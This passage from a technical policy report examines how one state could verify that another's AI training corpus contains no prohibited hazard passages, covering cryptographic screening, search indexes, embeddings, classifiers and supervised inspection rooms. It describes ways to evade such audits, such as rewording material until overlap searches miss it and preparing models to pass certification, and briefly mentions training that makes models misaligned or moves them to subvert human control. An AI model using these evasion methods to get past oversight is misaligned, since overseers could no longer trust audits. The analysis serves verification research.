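To get a keyed hash, the company disguises a piece with a random number. Separate computers called key servers apply the key to the disguised piece, and the company then removes the random number. Both the piece and its hash stay hidden from the key servers. The company sends the hash to the database, which holds only keyed hashes of the hazards. The database returns "accepted", "alert" or "denied", along with a signed and dated receipt showing how many pieces it checked and against which version of the list. An AI agreement could use similar receipts as evidence that a search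 took place.

Shamir's method splits the key into shares. In Baum and colleagues' example, any three of five key servers can apply the key together. They never assemble the whole key, and they regularly replace their shares with new ones. A thief would therefore have to break into three servers before the next replacement.

Baum and colleagues tested the system on 67 million base pairs (the letters of DNA) from more than 150,000 genes and shorter sequences that providers in the United States, Europe and China had made for customers. Over 99% of the sequences passed, and every one the system refused was closely related to a listed hazard. The early version could screen 10 billion base pairs a year for about $8,000. The researchers estimated that $50,000 of hardware would be enough to screen all the DNA synthesized in the world for the next five years.

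SecureDNA still relies on custodians. Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025) note in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* that the foundation generates the key, issues the certificates and releases the software. Everyone has to trust the foundation. Baum and colleagues say that, by design, nobody needs to know the complete list of hazards, but Sherman and colleagues describe a curator who holds it in readable form.

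The system must also limit how many pieces a company can check, since unlimited queries would let somebody reconstruct the list by guessing. Sherman and colleagues found a weakness in how the system's parts identified each other, which could have let an attacker get around those limits without breaking the cryptography. A later version of the software fixed it. SecureDNA also cannot do anything about laboratories that do not screen their orders.

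### Whether SecureDNA's design would work for a corpus

The volume of data looks manageable. State A's corpus has roughly 8 trillion words, at about six characters per word, and a search for passages inside documents might check a piece of text starting at each word. Baum and colleagues estimate that their $50,000 of hardware could screen several trillion base pairs a year. State A's own computers would have more to do, since 1,000 processor cores would take almost three months to prepare 8 trillion pieces at the speed of SecureDNA's software, about 1,100 base pairs a second on each core.

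The query limits would be harder to keep. A limit high enough for 8 trillion pieces would also let State A add many guesses about the hazard list. The database would have to send its answers only to State B, so that State A could not learn which guesses were right.

The two states could also do without the foundation. Each could hold one share of the key, and using the key would require both shares. Neither state could then test guesses alone, but either could stop the audit by refusing to take part.

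The biggest difference is motive. Baum and colleagues assume that a company running SecureDNA wants to avoid making hazards, and they accept that no software can stop a dishonest company from leaving an order unsubmitted. State A might have trained on the forbidden passages deliberately, and it could submit clean documents and get a genuine receipt. To rule this out, it would have to prove that the pieces it submitted came from the corpus it committed to.

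### Why matching is cheap and judging meaning is not

That proof is practical to compute because it involves only hashes. A hash function is a short, fixed series of operations, and checking whether two hashes are equal takes a single comparison. Rothblum reports on the blog of the company Succinct that proving a standard hash takes only a couple of hundred times as much work as computing it. His prover handles more than 660,000 steps of the BLAKE3 hash function per second on ten processor cores, and each step processes 64 bytes. At that speed, it could prove the hashes of State A's 50 terabytes in about two weeks.

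Judging what a document means requires something like a language model, which performs billions of multiplications per token. The proof has to cover all of them, along with functions that are awkward to express in exact arithmetic, so the same corpus would keep 1,000 H100s busy for 21 months.

SecureDNA avoids this problem by making the difficult judgements in advance. Its designers predict which variants of a dangerous sequence would still work and add them to the list. They also remove any piece that appears in harmless organisms. The encrypted search then only has to find exact matches. State B could likewise add paraphrases to its 50,000 passages, but a paragraph can be reworded in far more ways than anyone could list.

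### What a valid proof takes for granted

A zero-knowledge proof establishes only the statement the two sides wrote down, and only if the software is sound. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how now-patched flaws in a prover's code undermined one published proof.

A more basic problem is whether the auditor has the right data. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) argues that even an auditor everyone trusts cannot audit reliably without knowing that the audited data is the data the developer used.

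During training, the Arc system creates a short cryptographic receipt that links the model to its data. In a later audit, the parties use multi-party computation and check their inputs against the receipt. Arc also identifies any party that breaks off the computation, so no party can secretly stop an audit it expects to fail. But a receipt is reliable only if the training ran under multi-party computation or came with a zero-knowledge proof. Neither is feasible yet for a corpus like State A's, so State B would have to accept weaker evidence, such as replays of random parts of the run.

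A certificate can also be mathematically correct and still mislead. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., July 2026) examined nine schemes for certifying properties such as a model's accuracy or fairness without revealing the model, and found six at least partly vulnerable. The cryptography was sound, but the schemes did not prevent a developer from knowing the test data before committing to a model. The developer could then prepare a model that passed the audit and behaved quite differently afterwards.

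Luck and colleagues' remedy is to test with data independent of both the model and its training data. The developer must commit to the model before seeing the test, and the auditor needs fresh data for each audit if the developer learns much about the old set. Liang and colleagues already put the commitment before the test texts.

The same precaution would help State B. It should keep its 50,000 passages secret until State A has committed to the corpus and the model, and it should replace any passage that an audit reveals. Otherwise State A could delete only those passages before its next training run and then truthfully prove that the corpus contained nothing on the list.

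## What a verifier can ask and what each question can detect

An enclave, a jointly guarded data centre or a zero-knowledge proof can give State B a trustworthy answer, but only to a question both states have agreed on. The *query interface* is the set of questions a verifier may ask about the corpus, along with the form and number of answers allowed. State B might ask whether a particular document is present, which documents resemble it, or what share of the corpus comes from a particular website. Questions that depend on meaning can detect more kinds of violation than questions about exact wording, but they produce more errors.

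Most of the evidence on how well such queries work comes from published corpora, which researchers search mainly to check whether benchmarks, the standard tests for scoring models, have leaked into training data. State B's task is similar because it also involves searching trillions of words for a list of known passages. But benchmark questions usually leak by accident, whereas State A might be hiding something.

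| Query | What goes in | What comes out | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact document match | The hash of a whole document | Present or absent | Edited copies, and passages inside longer documents |
| Short-sequence match | A passage | Copied stretches, sometimes with counts and locations | Rewording and translation |
| Near-duplicate search | A passage or document | Texts with much the same wording | Thorough rewording and translation |
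| Embedding similarity | A passage | The texts closest to it in meaning | Facts spread over many documents |
| Classifier score | A category, such as weapons instructions | A score for each document | Material unlike the classifier's training examples |
| Summary statistics | A property, such as source or language | Counts and shares | Small violations and false labels |

### Exact copies of whole documents

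The simplest query hashes a document from State B's list and checks whether any of State A's documents has the same hash. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, used hashes to count duplicates in ten open corpora totaling more than 35 terabytes. About half the documents in RedPajama, a corpus built to reproduce Meta's Llama model, were duplicates.

A Bloom filter does the same job in much less space, but it gives some false alarms. It starts as a long row of zeros. Several hash functions turn each document into a few places in the row, and the program changes the zeros there to ones. Suppose the row has 12 places and there are three hash functions. One document hashes to places 2, 5 and 11, and another hashes to places 3, 5 and 8. A passage that hashes to places 2, 3 and 9 cannot be in the corpus, because place 9 is still zero. A passage that hashes to places 3,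 8 and 11 appears to be present, because all three places are ones, but this is a false alarm because neither document hashes to all three. The filter never misses a document that went into it, because the ones at that document's places remain.

A longer row produces fewer false alarms. With the best number of hash functions, the false-alarm rate is roughly 0.6185 raised to the number of bits per entry. At 10 bits per entry, State A's 10 billion documents need a 12.5-gigabyte filter, and the false-alarm rate is about 0.8%. State B should then expect about 410 false alarms from its 50,000 queries even if the corpus is clean. At 30 bits per entry, the filter takes 37.5 gigabytes and the expected number falls to about 0.03, or one false alarm in every 36 such audits.

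These figures cover only accidental matches. Like a list of hashes, a filter of whole documents catches only exact copies, so State B would do better to search for pieces of documents.

### Short sequences of words

Marone and Van Durme (2023), in *Data Portraits*, built a Bloom filter from the Pile, an open corpus of about 0.9 terabytes. They cut each document into consecutive 50-character pieces and stored these in the filter. To check a text, their software looks up the 50 characters starting at each position. Any copied run of at least 99 characters must contain a whole piece, so the filter will detect it. The filter takes 27 gigabytes, about 3% of the corpus size. In a small test that mixed text from the Pile with newer newspaper articles, it classified every text correctly, about 700 times faster than a full-text search engine.

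Shorter pieces are more likely to match by coincidence. In a large sample of the Pile, 79% of 10-character pieces also occurred somewhere else, compared with 7.5% of 25-character and 1.6% of 50-character pieces. However, matching on longer pieces misses more edited copies.

A filter of this kind for State A's 50 terabytes would hold a trillion pieces and take up about 1.75 terabytes, at the 14 bits per piece that Marone and Van Durme used. They designed their filter to give one false alarm per 1,000 lookups. If each of State B's passages is a kilobyte long, the audit needs about 48 million lookups and would produce about 48,000 false alarms. State B can avoid nearly all of them by counting only chains of three matching pieces, each starting where the last one ended. The expected number of false alarms then falls to about 0.04, provided errors are independent. However, detection is then certain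 only if the copied text is at least 199 characters long.

A suffix array can show which document matched and how often a phrase occurs, which a Bloom filter cannot. It lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there, so all the occurrences of a phrase are next to each other and a program can find them as a reader finds a word in a dictionary. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built suffix arrays for 5 trillion tokens. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, their software counts a phrase of any length in less than 20 milliseconds on average. The index takes 7 bytes per token, so an index of State A's corpus would take up about 88 terabytes.

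In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compressed the index to 44% of the size of the text. They indexed 46 terabytes, almost as much as State A's corpus, in 50 days on one machine, and calculated that 75 machines could have done it in 19 hours. Counting the occurrences of a very short phrase takes up to 0.4 seconds, and a phrase of 1,000 characters takes 8 to 25 seconds, depending on the corpus.

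They then searched three large corpora for questions from 24 benchmarks and flagged a question if at least 80% of its 50-character stretches appeared. In one web corpus, they flagged 40% of the sampled passages from SQuAD, a reading test. Some matches with very short questions were coincidences. For example, the benchmark question "Where do you buy vegetables?" also occurred in unrelated dialogue.

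*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of index to whole answers from a language model. It finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the model's 4.6 trillion tokens of training data. This takes about 4.5 seconds per answer, so checking 50,000 passages one after another would take about two and a half days. State B could use the method without choosing a piece length in advance. But if its list of passages is fixed, a single pass through the corpus is enough, so an index is worth building only if State B may return with new passages.

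All these tools depend on exact wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code after renaming the variables. Each new name split a matching stretch of code in two. On excerpts longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored about 30 to 45 percentage points below another method at ranking the true source first or near the top.

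*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the requirement by accepting similar words and allowing for missing or added ones. A search for "olympics gold medalist" also finds "olympic gold medallist". On 1.4 trillion tokens, 95% of searches took less than 0.28 seconds. The index and text together take 21.6 terabytes for a 6.7-terabyte corpus, so State A would need about 160 terabytes.

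The gain in the benchmark test was small. Exact matching flagged 338 of 2,564 questions, and the softer search flagged 36 more, of which 29 were real leaks. Several of these differed from the original only in a comma or a number. The softer search compares single words, so it cannot match "U.S." to "United States" or detect a fully rewritten sentence.

### Near-duplicates

A near-duplicate search measures how much wording two texts share. It lists the short word sequences in each text, then divides the number that occur in both by the number that occur in either. A ten-word sentence has eight three-word sequences, and changing one word in the middle alters three of them. The two versions share 5 of 11 sequences, a similarity of 45%. In an 800-word document, the same edit leaves the similarity above 99%.

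Comparing every pair of documents in this way would take too long. Developers therefore use MinHash, which applies many hash functions to a document's word sequences and keeps only the smallest result from each. The proportion of hash functions for which two documents have the same smallest result estimates their similarity. *LSHBloom* (2024) saves memory by storing groups of the results in Bloom filters.

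MinHash works well for finding repeated web pages but poorly for finding a passage inside a longer text. If State A pasted one of State B's one-kilobyte passages into a five-kilobyte document, the passage and the document would share only about a fifth of their sequences. A program that reports only similarities of 80% or more, a common setting, would miss the copied passage.

*FindMyText* (Olsen, Lison and colleagues, 2026) describes a search designed for this case. The software hashes four-word sequences and keeps a selection of the hashes with their positions. Any shared run of nine words always produces at least one matching hash. The software then looks for at least five matches close together, with nearly the same spacing in both texts. This tolerates differences in hyphens and capital letters, as well as small insertions.

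They tested it on 1,000 texts that each contained about half a page from the corpus, lightly edited and mixed with unrelated material, and on 1,000 look-alikes with no long copied stretch. On a corpus of 50.7 million web documents, a setting that caught 99% of the copies gave almost no false alarms. On scientific papers, 98% of the alarms were correct, which implies a false alarm for about 2% of the look-alikes. At that rate, State B would get about 1,000 false alarms from 50,000 clean passages, but only if every passage had such a close look-alike in the corpus.

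Each search of the web documents took about 0.45 seconds. State A has about 200 times as many documents. If search time grew in proportion, one machine would need about 51 days for 50,000 searches, and 60 machines would need less than a day.

Many of the look-alikes were paraphrases, which Olsen and colleagues wanted the software to ignore because copyright protects an author's wording, not the underlying ideas. An agreement on pathogens would cover the ideas, so answering "no" for a paraphrase, which is correct in a copyright dispute, could be a serious miss for State B.

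### Similarity of meaning

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The program computes a vector for each of State B's passages and for every piece of State A's corpus, then returns the pieces whose vectors are closest in direction to those of the passages. This can find paraphrases, and also translations if the model has been trained on both languages.

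Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, showed that matching words is not enough to detect benchmark questions in training data. They had a language model rewrite benchmark questions until an overlap search no longer detected them, then trained a model with 13 billion parameters on the rewritten questions. Its score on the original questions of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 54.8% to 85.9%.

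Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues found that rewording is common in real training data too (*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, 2026). They searched the data of Olmo 3, a language model with a public corpus, for texts that posed the same problem as a benchmark question in different words. They found at least one for 76% of the questions in CodeForces, a programming benchmark. Standard overlap checks would have removed very few of these texts, with the best single method catching only 6.5%.

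Embedding 260 gigabytes of this data took about two days on eight H100 chips. At that rate, 1,000 chips could embed State A's corpus in about three days. Deciding which similar texts are violations is harder. Among pairs with similarity scores above 0.8, 60% to 85% were true duplicates, while almost none were at the low end of the range. Lowering the threshold catches real paraphrases that a high one misses, but it also flags a much larger number of texts that are only on the same subject.

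Spiesberger and colleagues therefore asked an AI model to judge up to 100 candidates per question from each dataset. The model wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of non-duplicates and missed about 30% of one looser category of duplicates. If State B had 100 candidates judged for each of its 50,000 passages, the model would judge 5 million pairs and could raise up to 275,000 false alarms. A second, stronger model could remove many of them, as it did in the study, but somebody would still need a rule for doubtful cases.

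Embeddings cannot replace word matching, because they can miss copies that word matching finds easily. In the test by Olsen and colleagues, whole-document embeddings almost always scored the look-alikes above the real copies. A document that mixes half a page of an article with unrelated text resembles the article less than a paraphrase of the whole article does. Embedding smaller pieces would help, but State B would still be wise to ask for both kinds of search.

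### Classifier scores

A verifier can use a classifier to search for a category of text, such as weapons instructions. Developers train the classifier on labelled examples, and it then scores each document, for instance from 0 to 1, on how likely it is to belong to the category. The query might return the number of documents above an agreed score. Unlike a search for known passages, a classifier can detect material that State B has never seen.

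The result depends heavily on the tool. Elazar and colleagues measured toxic language in their corpora with both a classifier and a word list. The classifier flagged between 1% and 16.5% of documents, depending on the corpus, and the word list flagged between 0.01% and 16.6%. If an agreement forbade "toxic documents" without naming a test, the parties could dispute which figure applies.

A classifier's error rate also depends on the corpus. The same researchers used text patterns to find phone numbers, a simpler task than judging content, and checked 100 matches by hand in each corpus. They found that 94% of the matches in RedPajama were real phone numbers, compared with only 7% in a collection of image captions. State B could therefore measure a classifier's error rate on public web pages and still have little idea how it would perform on State A's archives. The two states would need to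 check a random sample from the archives themselves.

Rare violations make even a good classifier hard to use. Suppose it catches 95% of prohibited documents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 10,000 of State A's 10 billion documents are prohibited, it will flag 9,500 of those and about 100 million harmless ones. Fewer than one in 10,000 flagged documents will be prohibited. For half of them to be prohibited, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless document in a million. In practice, the classifier would mainly be used to select documents for closer reading by people or AI models.

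### Summary statistics

State B could also ask for totals, such as the number of documents from each website or the share of text in each language. These totals are easy to compute. Elazar and colleagues ran sixteen kinds of analysis, using a single machine with 224 processors for the counts and a search index for the rest.

An unusual total can lead a verifier to something undeclared. For example, almost 1% of the documents in the Pile were exactly 8,194 characters long, and they turned out to come from a set of mathematics exercises cut to that length. Similarly, State B might notice an unexpectedly large share of text from a virology database and ask about it.

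But counting by source requires reliable records of where each document came from, and only five of the ten corpora that Elazar and colleagues studied included web addresses. Small violations also barely change the totals, since 10,000 documents are only 0.0001% of State A's corpus. Statistics are therefore useful for checking quotas, such as a limit on how much text may come from one source, but they can't show that something is absent.

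### Why a clean answer does not prove that a corpus is harmless

If State B runs all six kinds of query and finds nothing, it should first check whether the queries covered all the data. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes software that removed benchmark text from the model's training data, with most of the effort going into a late stage called mid-training. Spiesberger and colleagues later found exact copies of at least 49.5% of one benchmark's test questions in the data for reinforcement learning. The developers had strong reasons to avoid this mistake and had published the data for anyone to check. They have since fixed it.

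State A might also have reworded prohibited material on purpose. Careless rewording is fairly easy to catch when there is a lot of it. If a search has a 6.5% chance of finding each reworded copy, and the corpus holds 100 independent copies, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.935¹⁰⁰, or 99.9%. That calculation fails if State A follows the procedure of Yang and colleagues and keeps rewriting each document until the overlap search misses it. State A would not need State B's hazard list to do this, because it could compare each new version with the original document, which it already has.

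The prohibited knowledge may also be spread across several documents. A passage on State B's list might combine five facts that appear in five different textbooks in State A's corpus. None of the textbooks resembles the passage, and a sensible classifier would not flag any of them, but a model trained on all five might be able to combine the facts. Lowering the threshold would not solve this, because the query would then flag much of ordinary chemistry or biology. State B would have to test what the finished model can do, although such tests cannot prove that the model lacks an ability.

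State B also cannot search for a hazard it has not thought of. Shen and colleagues similarly argue that it is very difficult to verify that a developer has disclosed all its data without knowing which items to test for. A classifier helps only if the unknown hazard resembles the examples it was trained on. Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026) that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned, meaning that it behaves in ways its developers did not intend.

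A clean result rules out word-for-word copies of the listed passages with near certainty, as long as the search covered the real corpus. It also makes careless violations unlikely, but State B should treat it as weak evidence that nobody made a determined effort to hide something.

### Turning a rule into a query

Some rules are easy to test because they describe the text itself. Others concern how someone obtained the text or what a model might learn from it.

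| Treaty rule | Suitable query | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| None of these 50,000 passages appears word for word | Short-sequence match | Very little, if the search covers all the training data |
| No more than 1% of the text comes from a given source | Source counts, or a random sample | Whether the source labels are correct |
| Nothing comes from these databases | Source counts, and a search for the databases' contents | Reworded or translated entries |
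| No passage on the list appears in other words | Embedding search, followed by a judge | How many paraphrases the search missed |
| No instructions for making a pathogen | Classifier, followed by closer reading | Where general biology ends and instructions begin |
| No personal data without consent | A search for names and phone numbers covers only half the rule | Whether the people consented, which requires other records |
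| Nothing that would help a model attack computers | None | Which ordinary data also teaches the skill |

Even the simplest rules need careful definitions. Shen and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as overlap between two documents, and that this depends on how long and distinctive the text is. A rule against "copying" would need to specify a minimum length and whether changes in punctuation matter. A rule that uses a classifier would need to specify the exact version and the score that counts as a violation. Both states should also agree beforehand on how many false alarms to expect and how to investigate them. Otherwise State B could present a false alarm as proof of cheating, or State A could dismiss a real match as a false alarm.

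A precise rule can still fail to achieve its purpose. Shen and colleagues call this a *specification gap*, and find it in existing laws that aim to protect people's data but require only general descriptions of a dataset. Baker and colleagues make the same distinction for international agreements. Verification can show that a state obeyed a technical rule, but determining whether the rule reduces the danger requires separate analysis.

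For example, an agreement could forbid a list of security databases and hacking exercises, and a thorough search might confirm that Moonshot had removed them all from its training data. Its model would still solve most of the tasks on the company's own hacking test.

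## People and AI models as readers of the corpus

Some rules can be checked only by reading the documents. A classifier may flag a page about growing bacteria, but somebody has to decide whether the page teaches biology or helps to make a weapon. State B would like its own experts to decide, but State A would worry about what they remember afterwards. Outsiders have already read secret training data and source code in supervised rooms, so the states would have some experience to draw on. They could instead have an AI model read the documents and then delete the model, but researchers have tried this only in small experiments.

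### Lawyers in a locked room

Copyright suits against OpenAI have produced the closest thing so far to an audit of a secret corpus. In 2024, the company agreed to show its training data to representatives of authors including Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates. According to Futurism, OpenAI had never shown the data to an outside party before. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reports that the authors' representatives had to work in a secure room, on a computer with no network connection.

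The New York Times and other newspapers negotiated similar access in a separate case, and a judge approved the terms on 4 October 2024. The main rules are in the *Stipulation and Order Re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2024).

| | What the newspapers could do | What OpenAI controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Visit on working days from 8:30 to 5:00, with five days' notice | The choice of site, either its San Francisco offices or another secure location |
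| Machines | Search from a secured laptop, and arrange for programs to run around the clock | The laptop and the host computer that held the data |
| Software | Request extra tools or files, seven days ahead and at their own expense | Approval, which it could not unreasonably withhold, and installation |
| Notes | Record file names, numbers of hits and match scores, but no training data | A ban on phones, cameras and drives, and supervision when the visitors copied their notes each evening |
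| Privacy | Talk unobserved in a nearby room with internet access | Watching from outside the inspection room, and only to prevent copying |
| Copies | Request "reasonable and limited portions" for court papers | Seven business days to hand them over or object |
| People | Send lawyers and experts who had signed a non-disclosure agreement | Five business days' warning of each name, identity checks and a daily log |

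If the two sides could not settle an objection, the court would decide.

These rules worked for the newspapers because their hazard list was, in effect, a set of published articles. State B's list is secret, but under the same rules State B would have to give State A the 50,000 passages one week before the search so that State A's staff could install them. The order also contains no commitment to the data. OpenAI had to produce the data as it kept it in the ordinary course of business, and could add files later. The newspapers relied on the penalties for deceiving a court.

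Control of the machines caused trouble within weeks. In November 2024, the newspapers' lawyers told the court that their side had spent more than 150 hours searching the data, and that OpenAI engineers had then erased the programs and search results on one of two virtual machines. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the folder structure and many file names, so the lawyers could no longer use it to show where the newspapers' articles had gone. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the deletion was deliberate. OpenAI blamed a settings change that the newspapers had requested, and denied that any files were lost. State B could avoid this kind of loss by having the machine send a hash of the results to both states every evening, and by keeping a sealed copy of the results under joint guard.

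Other suits have led to similar inspection rooms. In February 2025, authors suing Anthropic agreed with the company on a secure room and an offline computer with a directory of the training data (*Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order Re Inspection Data Protocol*, 2025). In March, the New York court approved nearly identical rules for Microsoft, but only for data used in post-training (*Stipulation and Order*, 2025). Microsoft maintained that it had taken no part in the other stages, and the newspapers reserved the right to challenge this. Courts can also order a developer to produce its training data rather than only allow inspection, as in a case described in Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025), where the security protocol was filed under seal.

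A judge can order a party to produce more evidence if the first set proves too narrow. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that the New York judge later ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs of its models' outputs. State B could not count on any court to order State A to produce more evidence.

### Inspecting Huawei's and Microsoft's code

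The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre comes closer to an audit between states. The Chinese company opened it in Banbury, England, in 2010, under an agreement with the British government, to examine the software in its telecoms equipment. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who held British security clearances. From 2014, an oversight board supervised the work, with a senior British cybersecurity official as chair and a Huawei executive as deputy chair. Outside auditors checked every year that the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters.

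In 2019, the board reported serious and systematic defects in Huawei's software engineering, which British officials did not attribute to interference by the Chinese state. It could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage the risks in the long term. Part of the problem was that Huawei's process for turning source code into finished software was so disorderly that the inspectors could not confirm that the code they had read was the code running in British networks.

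State B would have the same problem if it read State A's documents without a commitment tied to the model. The centre did show that a prover's employees can report findings that embarrass the prover, at least when a foreign government vets them and supervises their work. But Huawei wanted to sell equipment in Britain, and State A might have much less to gain from State B's approval.

Since 2003, Microsoft has run a programme that lets governments examine the source code of products such as Windows. It has opened Transparency Centers in several countries, including the United States, Belgium, Singapore and China, where officials look at the code in rooms that the company controls. These visits can reassure a government that is deciding whether to use a product. A corpus audit would be harder because State A's archives may contain secrets unrelated to the rule, and a reader might see them while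 looking for something else.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026, Anthropic gave a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. The six team members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, and cites training information as an example of commercially sensitive material. The evaluators are meant to see more than the public can and share their conclusions.

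Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, as Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require redactions. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

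OpenAI announced its own programme with four organisations on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a secure workplace on its premises, a procedure for disputes, and cooling-off periods for assessors. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

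None of these evaluators has described a task that consists of searching the training corpus. METR's November report is about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's tests for behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) comes closest. It describes a plan for six people to spend four months at OpenAI, partly to study whether training gives models a reason to subvert human control. They might need to look at some training material to answer that question, but they would be studying its effect on the model, not checking it against a list.

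State B could be given the same right METR has to say when a conclusion rests on hidden evidence, but it would still have to accept the conclusion on trust. METR can ask for that trust because it has a public record and no stake in a rival company. State A, however, would see any expert State B trusted as a possible spy.

### Readers under a treaty

MIRI's draft treaty would give inspectors from an international agency supervised access to all the data for training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. It would ban larger runs. A state planning a run within that range would have to report it to the agency beforehand. The state would log the inspectors' access, in as much detail as the data's sensitivity required, and protect the data against copying and leaks. The agency could refuse to allow the run if its inspectors did not get enough access.

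The clause would apply only to fairly small models. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so State A could use its 12.5 trillion tokens to train a model of up to about 13 billion parameters before reaching the ban. It would still have all 10 billion documents to show. The run would count as approved if the agency did not respond within 30 days, although the agency could extend the deadline. An inspector who read one document a minute, for the same hours as OpenAI's visitors, could read 510 a day, so the agency would need about 650,000 inspectors to finish in 30 days. In practice, its staff would have to rely on samples and search programs.

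The agency would keep what it learned to itself unless it found a violation. If it found one, it would have to give every member of the treaty enough information to judge the case. That protects State A from an unfair verdict, but an inspector's mistake could then spread State A's documents to all its rivals.

Harack and colleagues' proposal would release far less information. Software would normally do the checking, and human assessors would go to the neutral data centre only for cases the software could not settle. State A would approve which documents or summary figures the assessors could see. For each judgement, the assessors would send both states a single bit, yes or no, so State B would learn only whether the material complied.

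Assessors' memories cannot be wiped like a disk, so Harack and colleagues suggest restrictions that would continue after the work. A moderate version would ban assessors from working for any state or major AI company for several years. In the extreme version, they would live and work for years in places cut off from outside communication, and State A would check that they stayed cut off. Harack and colleagues think the extreme version would be unworkable in most cases, but might be worth the hardship if an important agreement would otherwise collapse.

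A ban on certain jobs would do little against an assessor who had secretly worked for State B all along. Isolation would work better, but few qualified biologists would agree to it, and those who did might not be typical of their profession. The states could reduce the danger by giving each assessor only a few unrelated documents. This would protect State A's archives but make it harder to notice a recipe spread over several texts.

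### An AI model that forgets

Unlike a person, a computer program can start each task with no memory of the last one. In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) propose using an AI model as the third party that both sides trust, an arrangement they call a *trusted capable model environment*. The two sides agree on a model, a prompt, the kind of input it will receive and the answers it may give. Each side then supplies its private data, and the only output is one of the agreed answers.

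One of their examples is close to State B's problem. A regulator wants to know whether a company stores passwords safely, and the company wants to protect its business secrets. They give a model access to the company's code and database, with a fixed instruction to answer "YES" only if the storage would endanger customers. The system blocks every output except "YES" and "NO". For a corpus, the instruction might be to answer "YES" if a document would help a reader make a pathogen. Neither state would have to write code that precisely defines such documents.

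Shumailov and colleagues set three requirements:

- The model must keep nothing from one task to the next.
- Information must flow only along fixed routes that both sides can verify.
- The model must be able to do the task, and both sides must have grounds to trust it.

They say current technology meets each of these only partly. An enclave could supply most of the isolation, but they warn that Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips do not protect data in the graphics processor's own memory as ordinary processors do. To be sure of clearing that memory, the operator has to switch the power off and on. They also offer a more drastic solution as a thought experiment, in which engineers build an open model into a chip, compare X-ray images of the chip with its blueprints, and run the chip inside a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

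The idea could also help with code that one side refuses to show. In the Gemini trial, AVERI had to accept some software it could not inspect. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that a public model could read such software inside the enclave and check it for problems the user is concerned about. They call the result a "soft guarantee", which seems right, since a model could miss a well-hidden backdoor.

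*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar arrangement for selling inventions. An inventor does not want to reveal an idea before the investor pays, and the investor does not want to pay before seeing it. Each side therefore sends an AI agent into an enclave, where the inventor's agent reveals the idea and the two agents bargain. If they agree, the enclave releases the deal, and if not, it deletes everything. In the paper's mathematical model of the bargaining, full disclosure becomes the inventor's best choice. Agents make mistakes, but a cap on what the investor's agent may spend and a minimum price for the inventor preserve most of the benefit.

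The analogy between an invention and a corpus is weakest when the secret is worth more than the enclave can protect. Stephenson and colleagues find that the inventor should then reveal part of the idea, which is still better than revealing none. If State A revealed only part of its corpus, it would defeat the audit, because State B would suspect that the rest contained the violation.

### What the experiments found

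Shumailov and colleagues tested whether Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, could reliably carry out a simple check. They gave it a thousand random graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. The model had to say whether a colouring with three colours was correct, meaning that no two joined points had the same colour. It was right only 35% of the time. It accepted only 14% of the correct colourings, though 83% of the colourings it accepted were correct. Today's models are far more capable, so these figures are a poor guide to their accuracy, but exact checks are still better left to ordinary programs. Even the 2024 model was right more often when it wrote a program to do the checking.

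Duddu and He (2026) report the most relevant experiment so far in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*. They ran three open language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in an enclave with an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100. The models answered questions about a private document, found the categories shared by several private lists, and searched a private database. The data came from public test sets, and the names and other details in it stood in for secrets.

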